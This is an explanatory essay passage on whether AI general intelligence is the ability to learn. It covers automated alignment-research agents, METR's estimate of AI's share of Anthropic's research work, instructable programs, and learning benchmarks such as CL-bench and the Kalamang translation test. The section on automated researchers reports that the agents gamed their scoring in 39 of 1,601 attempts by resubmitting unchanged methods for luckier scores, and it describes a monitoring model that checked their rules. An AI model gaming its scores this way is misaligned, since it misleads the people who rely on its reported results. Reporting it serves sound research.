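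*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes strong transfer among mathematics, coding and science, which it attributes to the large amount of such material in pretraining. It describes hardly any transfer for abstract logic, which is rarer in pretraining. Transfer can also be negative. Training only on very hard competition mathematics improved results on such problems but could make a model much worse at simple programming exercises. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other capabilities, which is consistent with these findings if "other" means office work.

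Training seems to carry over best to fields that pretraining covered well, where it may mainly teach a model to use knowledge it already has. Pretraining would have covered little about a laboratory's private way of preparing slides, though a model that has read a lot of cell biology would have some relevant knowledge.

Tests of office work can easily exaggerate how well a model transfers its skills to new kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval test has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Kourabi and Patel report that graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than an expert's in about 71% of comparisons. But developers hire similar professionals to write training tasks, so a good score may reflect training for those occupations.

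All these results concern how well a model performs on an unfamiliar task. A definition of general intelligence based on learning depends more on how quickly the model improves at that task. An experiment could train one copy of a model in ten environments and another in a thousand, then give both the same half-hour of teaching in something new. If the second copy learned more, job-by-job training would be improving the model's ability to learn as well as adding to its skills.

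### Counting the trainer as part of the system

A more ambitious reply is that AI can also do the training. If software identified the missing skill, wrote the tasks, built the grader and ran the reinforcement learning, the system as a whole would acquire new skills even though each finished model stayed fixed.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this idea before large language models were widely known. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that people call a child intelligent for her capacity to learn and an expert intelligent for his competence. Drexler imagines an expert who still solves difficult problems brilliantly while a drug prevents him from forming long-term memories. He thinks we would still recognise the expert's intelligence. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since each released version of a system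 can be a fixed piece of software.

Drexler writes that general intelligence requires "an open-ended ability to develop novel capabilities", but he denies that this ability has to be inside the system that uses the capabilities. In his "comprehensive AI services", AI consists of many services, some of which develop new ones. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he states the thesis as "Automated service development is general intelligence". If a hospital wanted a way to count macrophages, one service would discuss the request with the staff, another would design a tool, a third would build it, and others would look for faults. The tool might never change in use, but developers would collect data from all its copies and issue a better version.

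This agrees with Chollet, who also assigns intelligence to whatever produces the skill and none to the skill program. There is no obvious reason why a learner must be a single neural network. But an AI company, with its staff and computers, could always acquire new skills, and nobody would call it an AGI for that reason. Drexler's reply therefore works only to the extent that the services can do the development without the staff. Under the ARC Prize Foundation's definition, the services must also be efficient, so a collection that spent $20,000 on each small task would not qualify, even though it would be a general learner.

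Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes two routes to advanced AI. On the *task-based* route, developers train systems separately for each task they want done. On the *generalisation-based* route, a system applies what it learned elsewhere to new tasks, with little or no training on those tasks. His model for the second route is human beings, who can do mathematics without having evolved specifically for it. He expected the task-based route to make a lot of progress where data is plentiful, but to have trouble with jobs such as running a company, which few people do and where the results take years to appear.

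Today's laboratories combine the two routes. They pretrain a model to give it broad knowledge, which it can apply to tasks nobody planned, and then use reinforcement learning to train it on a list of particular jobs. Automating the second stage would make the task-based route much cheaper, but the model would still need tasks to practise on, and some tasks, such as writing a ten-year plan for a company, can't be reliably graded within an hour.

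### Agents that improve other models' training

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much of a training project AI can take over. They gave agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, making up claims and telling users what they want to hear.

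For each kind, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results. Each attempt began in a fresh session, so an agent's only record of what it had tried before was a file of notes.

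On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that rose from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The scoring program combined the scores from three to five tests using their geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If a method closed half the gap on two tests and achieved nothing on the third, its ordinary average would be 0.33 but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore had to improve the behaviour on all the tests. The researchers found that improvements from optimising for a single test did not carry over to others.

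With several tests, the methods did carry over. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computation for the language model, compared with $150 an hour for a person. The comparison was not quite fair, because the people had at most eight hours and could not test their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Starting an agent from a human idea made no difference.

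In a further experiment, a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised that version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Anthropic had already given the early version some training in good behaviour, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

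People still made many of the decisions in the main experiment.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which behaviours to correct, and in which models | People |
| Which tests to use and how to combine them | People |
| What data and methods to forbid | People |
| How much time and computation to allow | People |
| Which training method to try, and on what data | Agents |
| Whether a method kept to the rules | A monitoring model, applying people's rules |
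| When to stop | People's rule: after 48 hours, or when scores stopped rising |

The agents took over the work on data and method, which is a large part of the skilled work. People still controlled the choice of tasks, the scoring and the stopping rule, so they still directed the training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest dividing the work so that people choose or build the tests and later refine what the agents find.

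In answer to this reply, Dwarkesh Patel says it's very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. The agents in the experiment had no lasting memory beyond their notes, but they still found better ways to train other models. So an agent doesn't need human-like learning to improve a model's training when it has a clear score to aim at. Inventing a new way for machines to learn is a much less clearly defined problem, and Patel may still be right about that.

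Other work is harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on problems without a clear test may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Because the work looks convincing, everyone could become confident of a false result. Labelling macrophages poses the same problem on a small scale. A system that labelled the laboratory's slides itself and trained on those labels might learn its own mistakes, so someone who can recognise a macrophage has to check the labels.

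Even with clear tests, the researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

### How much of the research AI does at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a leading company comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, it examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. It roughly estimates AI's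 share at 80%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

If we take both estimates at face value, progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. This large effect comes from adding AI to a staff of researchers, but Drexler's reply depends on how fast progress would be if the researchers left. METR heard from Anthropic that AI speeds up the work mainly by assisting people and not through fully autonomous contributions, though it saw some signs that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

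In informal polls, employees with access to the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same factor. For example, if AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. Similarly, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that coding is only part of research. He estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

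Outsiders can't check exactly which decisions the researchers kept, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes human researchers as still in control of the process. So the company is learning faster with AI's help, but it's too early to credit that learning to the AI alone.

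A smaller version of Drexler's system may be closer. In the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, five agents working for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would cost $960, not counting the chips for training. If agents could do the engineering for the biologist's macrophages at a similar price, most of the remaining expense would be the hundred hours she spends labelling slides. To cut her labelling to half an hour, the agents would have to learn what she wants from a short explanation and a few corrections, as a new assistant would.

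## Programs meant to be taught by being told, from the Advice Taker to the new employee

A biologist can teach a new assistant a task just by saying what she wants in words the assistant already understands. Researchers hoped to teach machines this way before the field had a name. Some people think a machine that anyone can teach in ordinary language already has a general ability to learn, because it no longer needs its makers for each new task.

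### The child machine and the Advice Taker

Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers could write a program able to imitate an adult in conversation if they worked steadily for fifty years and threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed simulating a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child. If the machine learned poorly, the experimenter would change its design and try again.

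Teaching by reward and punishment alone would be far too slow. Turing points out that a pupil taught only this way receives at most one bit of information per reward or punishment. His example is a child who has to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing its words and being hit for every wrong guess. At five bits a word, Shieber's estimate for English, 250 words would take at least 1,250 yes-or-no signals, but a teacher could read them aloud in two minutes. Turing proposed using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, then doing most of the teaching in that language.

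He also sketched how such a machine might act on an order. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine stores the fact that the teacher said it. It already holds the statement that everything the teacher says is true, so it can infer the order itself. Its makers have built it to carry out any order it infers this way.

McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store sentences in a formal language and deduce what followed from them. Earlier programs could prove theorems, but their methods for finding a proof were part of the code. In the Advice Taker, those methods would be sentences too, so a user who knew hardly anything about how the program worked could improve it by telling it something.

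McCarthy observed that people program computers mostly with commands, but instruct one another mostly by describing the situation, adding a few commands for what they want done. Descriptions let listeners use what they already know. A new assistant who hears that the courier comes at four can work out when to have the parcels ready. McCarthy said that a program has common sense if it automatically draws a wide enough range of such immediate conclusions.

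McCarthy's ultimate aim was a program that learned from experience as well as people do, and he argued that people must be able to tell a program something before it can learn it. Arthur Samuel's draughts program could adjust the weight it gave to different features of a position, but no program could discover an abstract principle of strategy. McCarthy thought that a machine could probably discover an abstraction only if it could represent that abstraction fairly simply. Random changes to a program or a neural network are very seldom useful, and a small change to an idea may require a large and complicated change to the code, even if a language can express the idea in one sentence.

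McCarthy's claim is false as a general rule, because Agent57 learned *Skiing* without any means of being told anything. The claim is more plausible if it is about learning quickly, since an instructor could have explained in a sentence much of what Agent57 took 41 years of play to learn.

### Teaching a robot to pick up a block

The Advice Taker's users would have had to write in something like formal logic. Later researchers in *interactive task learning* tried to build programs that people could teach through conversation. Huffman and Laird (1995), in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, began with the complaint that engineers had to shut a system down and program it for each new task, which is close to the dependence objection. Their program, Instructo-Soar, took instructions in English and controlled a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks, buttons and a light. At the start, the program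 could move the robot to a table, open and close its hand, and move its arm, but it had no procedure for picking things up.

| Instruction | What the program does | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the red block" | Finds no matching action and asks for instructions | A new action with a blank for the object, and a link to it from the words "pick up" |
| "Move to the yellow table" | Moves there | A literal record that this was the first step in picking up the red block |
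| "Move the arm above the red block" | Cannot do so with its arm lowered, and asks for help | A literal record of the step |
| "Move up" | Raises the arm, which makes the previous step possible | A general rule: to get above an object on the table where the robot is, raise the arm |
| "Move down", "Close the hand", "Move up" | Carries out each in turn | Literal records of the three steps, in order |
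| "The operator is finished" | Compares the room with how it was at the start | A guess at the goal: the robot is at a table and holds the block, with block and hand raised |

The program shows its guess to the instructor, who can say that being at the table doesn't matter. The program can now repeat the lesson, but only with the red block and from the same starting position.

To generalise, the program recalls each instruction, simulates carrying it out, and works out which facts the simulated success depended on. These facts become conditions of the new rule: the block must be on the table and small enough to grip, and the hand must be open. The program drops the table's colour because it made no difference. The robot can then pick up a green block from a different table without help.

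The program can generalise the whole lesson at once, which stops the robot for about eleven seconds, or one step at a time as it repeats the task. With the slower method, it needed nine attempts to learn a nine-step procedure for placing one block to the left of another. When the instructor divided the procedure into smaller skills, it needed six attempts, although the number of instructions rose to thirteen. It kept the smaller skills and could use them in other tasks.

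One lesson was enough because the program already knew a lot about what its movements did. In Chollet's terms, it had the right priors. Huffman and Laird removed some of this knowledge, including the fact that closing the hand around a block leaves the robot holding it. The simulation then no longer reached the goal, and the program had to guess which conditions mattered. Its new rule applied only to blocks, and included blocks too big to grip.

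The instructor also could not interrupt Instructo-Soar, and the program could not correct a false belief. Its grasp of English was fixed. Language models have since removed much of the limit on English. In *VAL*, Lawley and MacLellan (2023) used one to translate ordinary speech into actions, while a conventional program learned and stored the tasks. When told to grab a cup and clean it, VAL asks how to clean a cup. Most people who tried VAL in a video game successfully taught it in language that felt natural.

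### Three grades of teachability

The lesson with the red block involves three abilities, each more demanding than the one before.

1. *Following* is carrying out an instruction with skills the pupil already has. The robot does this when it closes its hand on command.
2. *Session learning* is acquiring a new skill during a lesson, well enough to use it in cases the teacher did not go through. The robot does this when it picks up the green block.
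3. *Lasting learning* is keeping the skill after the session and building on it. The robot does this when it uses "pick up" as one step in a longer task.

Instructo-Soar achieved lasting learning three decades ago, but only in a room full of blocks, and it plainly wasn't generally intelligent. So we also need to ask how broadly a system can learn at each grade.

Language models have a much wider range. Their users now write "skills", packages of instructions and reference material that a model reads when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Adding skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% without changing the models' weights. McCarthy wanted statements to improve a program in roughly this way. But a package may spell out the whole procedure, so a model could achieve much of this gain just by following the steps.

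*CL-bench* (2026) tests learning within a session more directly, using 500 sets of material that contain knowledge models could not have learned in pretraining. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of the tasks that depended on this material. Newer models may do much better. Experiments with a single grammar book examine the same ability in more detail.

The most ambitious test of lasting learning is *Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026. It has 120 series of five assignments, and each series is set in one job. In one series, a chip company uses an old processor design. The system first lists what has changed in the latest version, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the repairs to the old design, checks its security and writes corrections for customers, drawing on its earlier findings. The models' weights stay fixed, but the harness can save notes. A system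 that fails an assignment gets some feedback and a second attempt. If it fails again, the series ends.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, completed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 28 of the 120 series. These figures understate how well it did on the assignments it attempted, because one failure also loses every later assignment in the series. The system passed the first assignment in 86% of the series. At each later stage, it passed between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached, with no steady decline, though the series that got that far were probably the easier ones.

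It is also hard to tell how much of this success came from learning. Files and records from one assignment remain available in the next, so a system may do well simply by reading its earlier work. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would require a separate comparison, with the harness's memory reset before each series.

### Tests that include a period of training

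To earn a degree, Goertzel's robot student would have to retain what it learned, because second-year courses assume knowledge from the first year. The test was more informative when he proposed it in 2012 than it is now, because a language model's pretraining covers most of the established subjects that universities teach. The model might pass many of the examinations without attending a lecture, and a degree earned by already knowing the material would not show that it can learn.

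In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the machine-learning researcher and educator Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, a shorter test built around a job. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a computer or a skilled professional, who has internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback. A computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

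The judge does not reveal the work in advance, because Ng thinks developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of questions. This secrecy brings the test much closer to the open list. Several days of work are also harder to prepare for than the single hour that Block's programmers covered.

Still, a system could pass without learning anything. Ng gives training only as an example of what a judge might include, and he scores the finished work, so a model whose developer had already trained it to answer calls could ignore the lessons. The judge could prevent this by inventing a company with unusual rules. Unlike a human recruit, a model can be copied, so a better check would be to give the same work to a second copy that skipped the lessons. The difference between their results would show how much the first copy had learned.

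Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, would judge a system by how it learns on the job. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the term "AGI" arose as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as programs that could only play chess, so people came to imagine a system that could do everything. Pretraining reinforced this idea because more of it improved models at almost everything at once. In his view, the term and pretraining together set a target beyond human intelligence. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", since any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead.

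Sutskever imagined releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows very little. People would send it off to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job partly by trial and error. Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all, and Sutskever agreed.

Sutskever's remark about human beings makes sense only if AGI means having all the skills already. If AGI is instead defined by the ability to learn, people are the standard it has to meet. So he and the supporters of that definition want much the same machine, although he uses "AGI" in the first sense. He also admitted that nobody yet knows how to build his student. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall, because models generalise much less reliably than people do.

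### How much an apprentice has to do for herself

People who value teachability disagree about how much of it general intelligence requires. Some think it is enough to learn within a session, others require the learning to last, and others think that a pupil who needs a teacher for every task still lacks something. An ordinary joiner's apprentice is a useful test of all three views, because nobody doubts that she has general intelligence.

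Those who think learning within a session is enough point out that people learn most tasks by being told or shown. If an apprentice can cut a good joint after a morning's instruction, nobody objects that she didn't invent the joint. Those who hold this view can also answer the dependence objection directly, since the user, not the maker, teaches the model each task.

Suppose, though, that the apprentice forgot each day's lessons overnight. She could still do any job that a morning's teaching covers, but she could never become a joiner, because many of the skills take months of practice and depend on earlier ones. A notebook would help with measurements and procedures, as a harness's saved notes help a model, but less with judging how hard to push a chisel, which is difficult to put into words. Session learning is therefore a real ability to learn new things, but it does not cover everything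 an ordinary apprentice can learn.

This supports the demand for lasting learning. *Real AGI*, a 2024 essay, makes the same demand, arguing that a fully general system must be able to think about subjects outside its training data. The essay says people learn continuously in at least four ways: they hold things in mind briefly, remember particular events, gradually update their knowledge and habits, and learn from reward. It credits the language-model agents of the time with "one and a fraction" of these.

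The apprentice also shows that the requirement can't be very strict. She can forget a joint she cut once, two years ago, and have to look it up, as long as she keeps enough from her first year to manage the work of her third. By the same standard, a model that could do third-year work by reading its own notes would meet the requirement.

Models are not yet good at writing such notes. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, had models write instructions for 20 kinds of task, then gave the instructions to one fixed agent. The agent succeeded in 10% of cases with no instructions, 27% to 31% with the models' instructions, depending on the method, and 74.5% with instructions written by people. The comparison favours the people, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent usually failed without instructions and could do with the human ones. Even so, the models clearly left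 out much of what the agent needed.

The remaining objection is that a pupil who has to be taught each task also needs someone else to notice what needs learning. The apprentice's master does most of this at first. He decides that she is ready to make drawers and sees that her joints are loose before she does.

This objection confuses two kinds of noticing. The first is realising that you don't know how to do what you've been asked to do. An apprentice who couldn't do this would make many avoidable mistakes, so it seems to be part of being able to learn. But it isn't especially rare in machines. Instructo-Soar asked for help whenever it got stuck. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* describes a later agent that asks its teacher about words it doesn't know.

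The other kind is noticing that work which seems to be going well could be better, or that a skill nobody has mentioned would be worth having. Huffman and Laird recognised that Instructo-Soar could not do this, because a program that asks only when it is stuck will never ask about a method that works but wastes time. When experienced craftsmen advise other people, they spend much of their time pointing out such things.

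Current models also depend on teachers for some of this. On one group of office tasks, Zhong and colleagues let a model revise its own instructions over four rounds. Its results improved after the first revision and then fell sharply. When a teacher answered the model's questions after each failure, its results kept improving through the last round. In the main experiment, however, which had fewer rounds and a wider range of tasks and models, self-revision did slightly better on average than teaching (31% against 27%).

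Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic Skill Learning*, studied when a teacher is most useful. In their experiments, one AI model practised a task and wrote its own instructions while a stronger model watched and commented. They then tested the instructions on new tasks of the same type.

| Who wrote the instructions, and with what help | Average score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 72.3% |
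| The stronger model | 72.8% |
| The pupil, with comments after it had finished | 74.8% |
| The pupil, with comments at regular intervals during practice | 80.1% |
| The pupil, with comments during practice, only on unresolved questions | 80.5% |

Comments during practice helped more, probably because the pupil could still test them and change what it tried next. As practice went on, the pupil needed fewer new lessons. The teacher used 62% less text when it commented only on unresolved questions instead of at regular intervals, and the results were no worse. So the need for a teacher is a matter of degree and can shrink within a single course of practice.

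*Continual Learning Exam* proposes a scale for this kind of independence. At the bottom, fixed rules determine what a system learns from and what it keeps. At higher levels, the system makes these decisions itself, then does so in unfamiliar fields, then designs its own investigations. At the top, it chooses which research problems to pursue. The paper places current agents at the bottom, with some signs of the next level.

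Most apprentices would not reach the top of that scale either. A joiner who never chooses a research problem, and learns each new technique because a customer or employer asks for it, has still learned a trade. It is reasonable to expect a general learner to recognise when it is stuck and to find many of its own mistakes, because otherwise its teacher has to do much of the learning. But requiring it to choose what to learn would exclude many competent people.

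## Translating a language learned from one grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and rarely appears on the web, so language models learn almost nothing about it in pretraining. But the linguist Eline Visser has written a 500-page grammar of it and a dictionary with more than 3,000 definitions. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested session learning, the ability to pick up a new skill during a lesson, by putting such materials into models' context windows and asking the models to translate between Kalamang and English. A person who had studied the same materials did better. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, whose context window could hold the whole grammar, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

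That comparison is shaky. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy, and that the human learner may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Google then asked that learner, who was not fluent, to grade both Gemini's translations and their own.

### Explanations and example sentences

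Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book the model was learning from. Less than a fifth of the grammar is Kalamang sentences and words with translations, and the rest explains how the language works. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Google's model. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short runs of letters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

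| What the prompt contained | Length in words | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples, as printed | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The examples, tidied and labelled word by word | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
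| Five examples chosen for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations helped less than a word list one-ninth as long. Gemini scored 0.7 points higher into Kalamang and 0.3 points lower into English with the whole book than with the better of the two full sets of examples. A small translation program trained for an hour on the example sentences, without the explanations, scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

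Most of this seems to come from vocabulary. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores fairly well from the share of the test's words that also appeared in the prompt. The explanations quote some Kalamang words, which may be why they helped at all.

The examples did contain some explanation, though. In the labelled version, each part of a Kalamang sentence has its meaning or grammatical role written beneath it, so a reader can see that *sor* means "fish" and that the ending *-at* marks the fish as the object. With the same sentences but no labels, translation into Kalamang scored 26.6, seven points lower. The labels made no useful difference to translation into English. Some of the gain must come from the word meanings the labels supply, but they are also a very compact way for a linguist to teach grammar.

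Gemini could use grammar in other tasks too, if the grammar was summarized briefly. Aycock and colleagues added a list of Kalamang's main features, such as its word order, to the examples and asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. Gemini scored up to 3 percentage points higher with the list and examples than with the examples alone, and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book. Visser wrote her grammar for linguists, and a textbook for beginners might have taught the model more.

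The model's scores roughly tripled, so it did learn something within the session, but it seems to have learned mainly from examples, which makes it much harder to teach. A good human pupil who hears that objects take the ending *-at* can apply the rule to any noun, while this model apparently needed many of the book's 1,200 or so translated sentences. A manager can usually explain an office procedure but seldom has a thousand worked examples of it. Aycock and colleagues tentatively add that people tend to learn this kind of problem-solving better from explained examples than by working out the pattern alone, whereas the models did better with examples without explanations.

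### Rules that experts made up for the test

Knowing the right words earns a lot of credit on a translation test. *CL-bench*, the test of learning from supplied material where GPT-5.1 scored 23.7%, depends much more on rules. Experts spent about 20 hours on each set of material. They invented things such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, altered real scientific definitions, or used very obscure documents. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so pretraining alone was almost useless.

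One task uses a manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusting wind and tells the model to use a command that skips the safety checks. The manual contains no such command, and it requires the operator to request airspace. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented command, but the safe procedure it offered left out the airspace request and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four requirements, so it failed the task.

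This all-or-nothing marking makes the scores look worse than many of the answers were. An average task has 16.6 requirements. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each one would meet all of them only about a quarter of the time, which is roughly GPT-5.1's score. Requirements probably tend to fail together, in which case GPT-5.1's true rate for each requirement is lower than 92%. Even so, a model that fails three-quarters of the tasks may have learned most of the material.

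The failures came partly from not learning the material and partly from carelessness. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the material, 62% misapplied something and 35% broke a formatting instruction, and many did more than one of these. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its material, and nearly three-quarters to an explicit statement there, so better searching would not have fixed much. Twelve methods for helping models use such material brought only limited gains over putting all of it in the prompt.

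CL-bench also suggests that the lesson from Kalamang, that language models learn from examples and ignore explanations, isn't generally true. The models it tested scored about 6 percentage points higher on average when the material stated the rules than when they had to work out a pattern from data. They did best with regulations set out like a reference manual, where every model solved more than 29% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models scored below 15% on newly invented mathematics. A regulation can often be applied one clause at a time, but a mathematical definition may make no sense until the reader has understood several others.

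### Models that have never met the subject

Even a fictional legal system has courts, contracts and precedents, which a model has already learned about in pretraining. Researchers have begun training models on restricted text to see whether they can learn completely unfamiliar concepts.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained only on English text from before 1931. They gave models of this kind a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write others. They counted a problem as solved if any of a model's 100 attempts worked. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes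 it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This suggests that the model had some idea of reversing an operation.

Larger models of this kind did better, though progress was slow. Some later text had leaked into the training data, since the model had information about the United Nations. Leaked text about computers could only have made the programming test easier, so it doesn't explain the poor results. But the models had only sample programs to learn from, with no manual or teacher, so the test measured learning from examples.

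*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) did include explanations. The researchers took a large collection of educational web pages and removed almost everything that American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about eleven. They trained a model with 5 billion weights on the remaining text, and an identical one on unfiltered text. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model trained on the filtered text replied that it was a cat with two faces.

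They then tried to teach the restricted model more advanced mathematics in its context window. For each kind of problem, they wrote three worked solutions by hand. The model's answers became shorter, like the examples, but its scores improved only slightly on elementary problems and not at all on harder ones. When they supplied explanations instead, neither the answers nor the scores changed.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks that a model can't learn new concepts from its context window, because Li and colleagues also found that changing the weights with reinforcement learning did not help much. After training on questions that included advanced ones, the model did no better on hard problems than after the same training on elementary questions. Only pretraining on the advanced material made a large difference. The model seems to have learned poorly by every method except pretraining,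 the slowest, so we can't infer much from its failure about whether fixed weights were to blame. Li and colleagues also note that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest models.

### Saxophone pupils and their notes

Dwarkesh Patel, who argued that no fixed set of trained skills could automate a job, thinks written instructions are a poor way to teach some skills. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who stops each pupil at her first mistake, sends her away and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the instructions and tries to play the same piece. Nobody will learn to play this way, however much the teacher improves the instructions. Patel thinks users have to teach language models like this, because all they can do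 is keep improving the prompt.

The comparison understates what a model can do within one session. The model can try a task repeatedly, see the results and correct itself, and it has to rely on notes only between sessions. Notes can also be very effective, as the human-written instructions were in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, at least for tasks that people can describe well in writing.

Patel's argument is most convincing for skills that are hard to describe, such as recognising an unusual cell or judging when a client is about to walk away. A harness could save recordings of earlier attempts as well as written advice, but a child with a perfect recording of every music lesson would still have to practise, because her ear and fingers have to change.

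### A linear algebra textbook

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the stronger claim that a model can't learn even a purely intellectual subject from text in its context window if the subject is deep enough and pretraining didn't cover it. His example is linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices (tables of numbers that can represent operations such as rotations and stretches).

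Suppose a developer removes linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the trained model's context window and asks it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail, even with unlimited space for notes.

His argument starts from how the subject's concepts depend on one another. A textbook sentence about multiplying by an elementary matrix after a row operation means nothing to someone who has never heard of matrices or row operations, and the sentences that define those terms use other unfamiliar ones. A student can get through such a book because her brain changes as she reads. After some weeks, a sentence that was nonsense is about things she partly understands, and she can use it to understand the next one. Her notes are useful to her by then, but if she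 could send them back to herself at the start of the course, they would help her little more than another textbook.

A language model's weights do not change as it reads. It writes one piece of text at a time, and for each piece the whole context passes through the same network. Byrnes concludes that the model processes the textbook "with fresh eyes" every time. The model does keep some intermediate results between pieces to save computation, but the same fixed weights produced them.

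The other part of the argument is that, for each word, the model can work through only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. The network consists of layers, often around a hundred, and each layer works on the output of the one below it. When the model processes a new word, a layer can use information about earlier words, but only what lower layers computed. The bottom layers can't use the top layer's result for one word when they process the next, except through the word the model wrote.

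Suppose a network has 100 layers and needs 30 of them to understand an unfamiliar mathematical concept from its definition. If each new concept depends on the previous one and needs another 30 layers, the network would run out on the fourth. Linear algebra has much longer chains of dependent concepts than that. A model that learned linear algebra in pretraining wouldn't have this problem, because its weights would let it recognise a determinant or an eigenvector almost at once.

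### Notes that a model writes for itself

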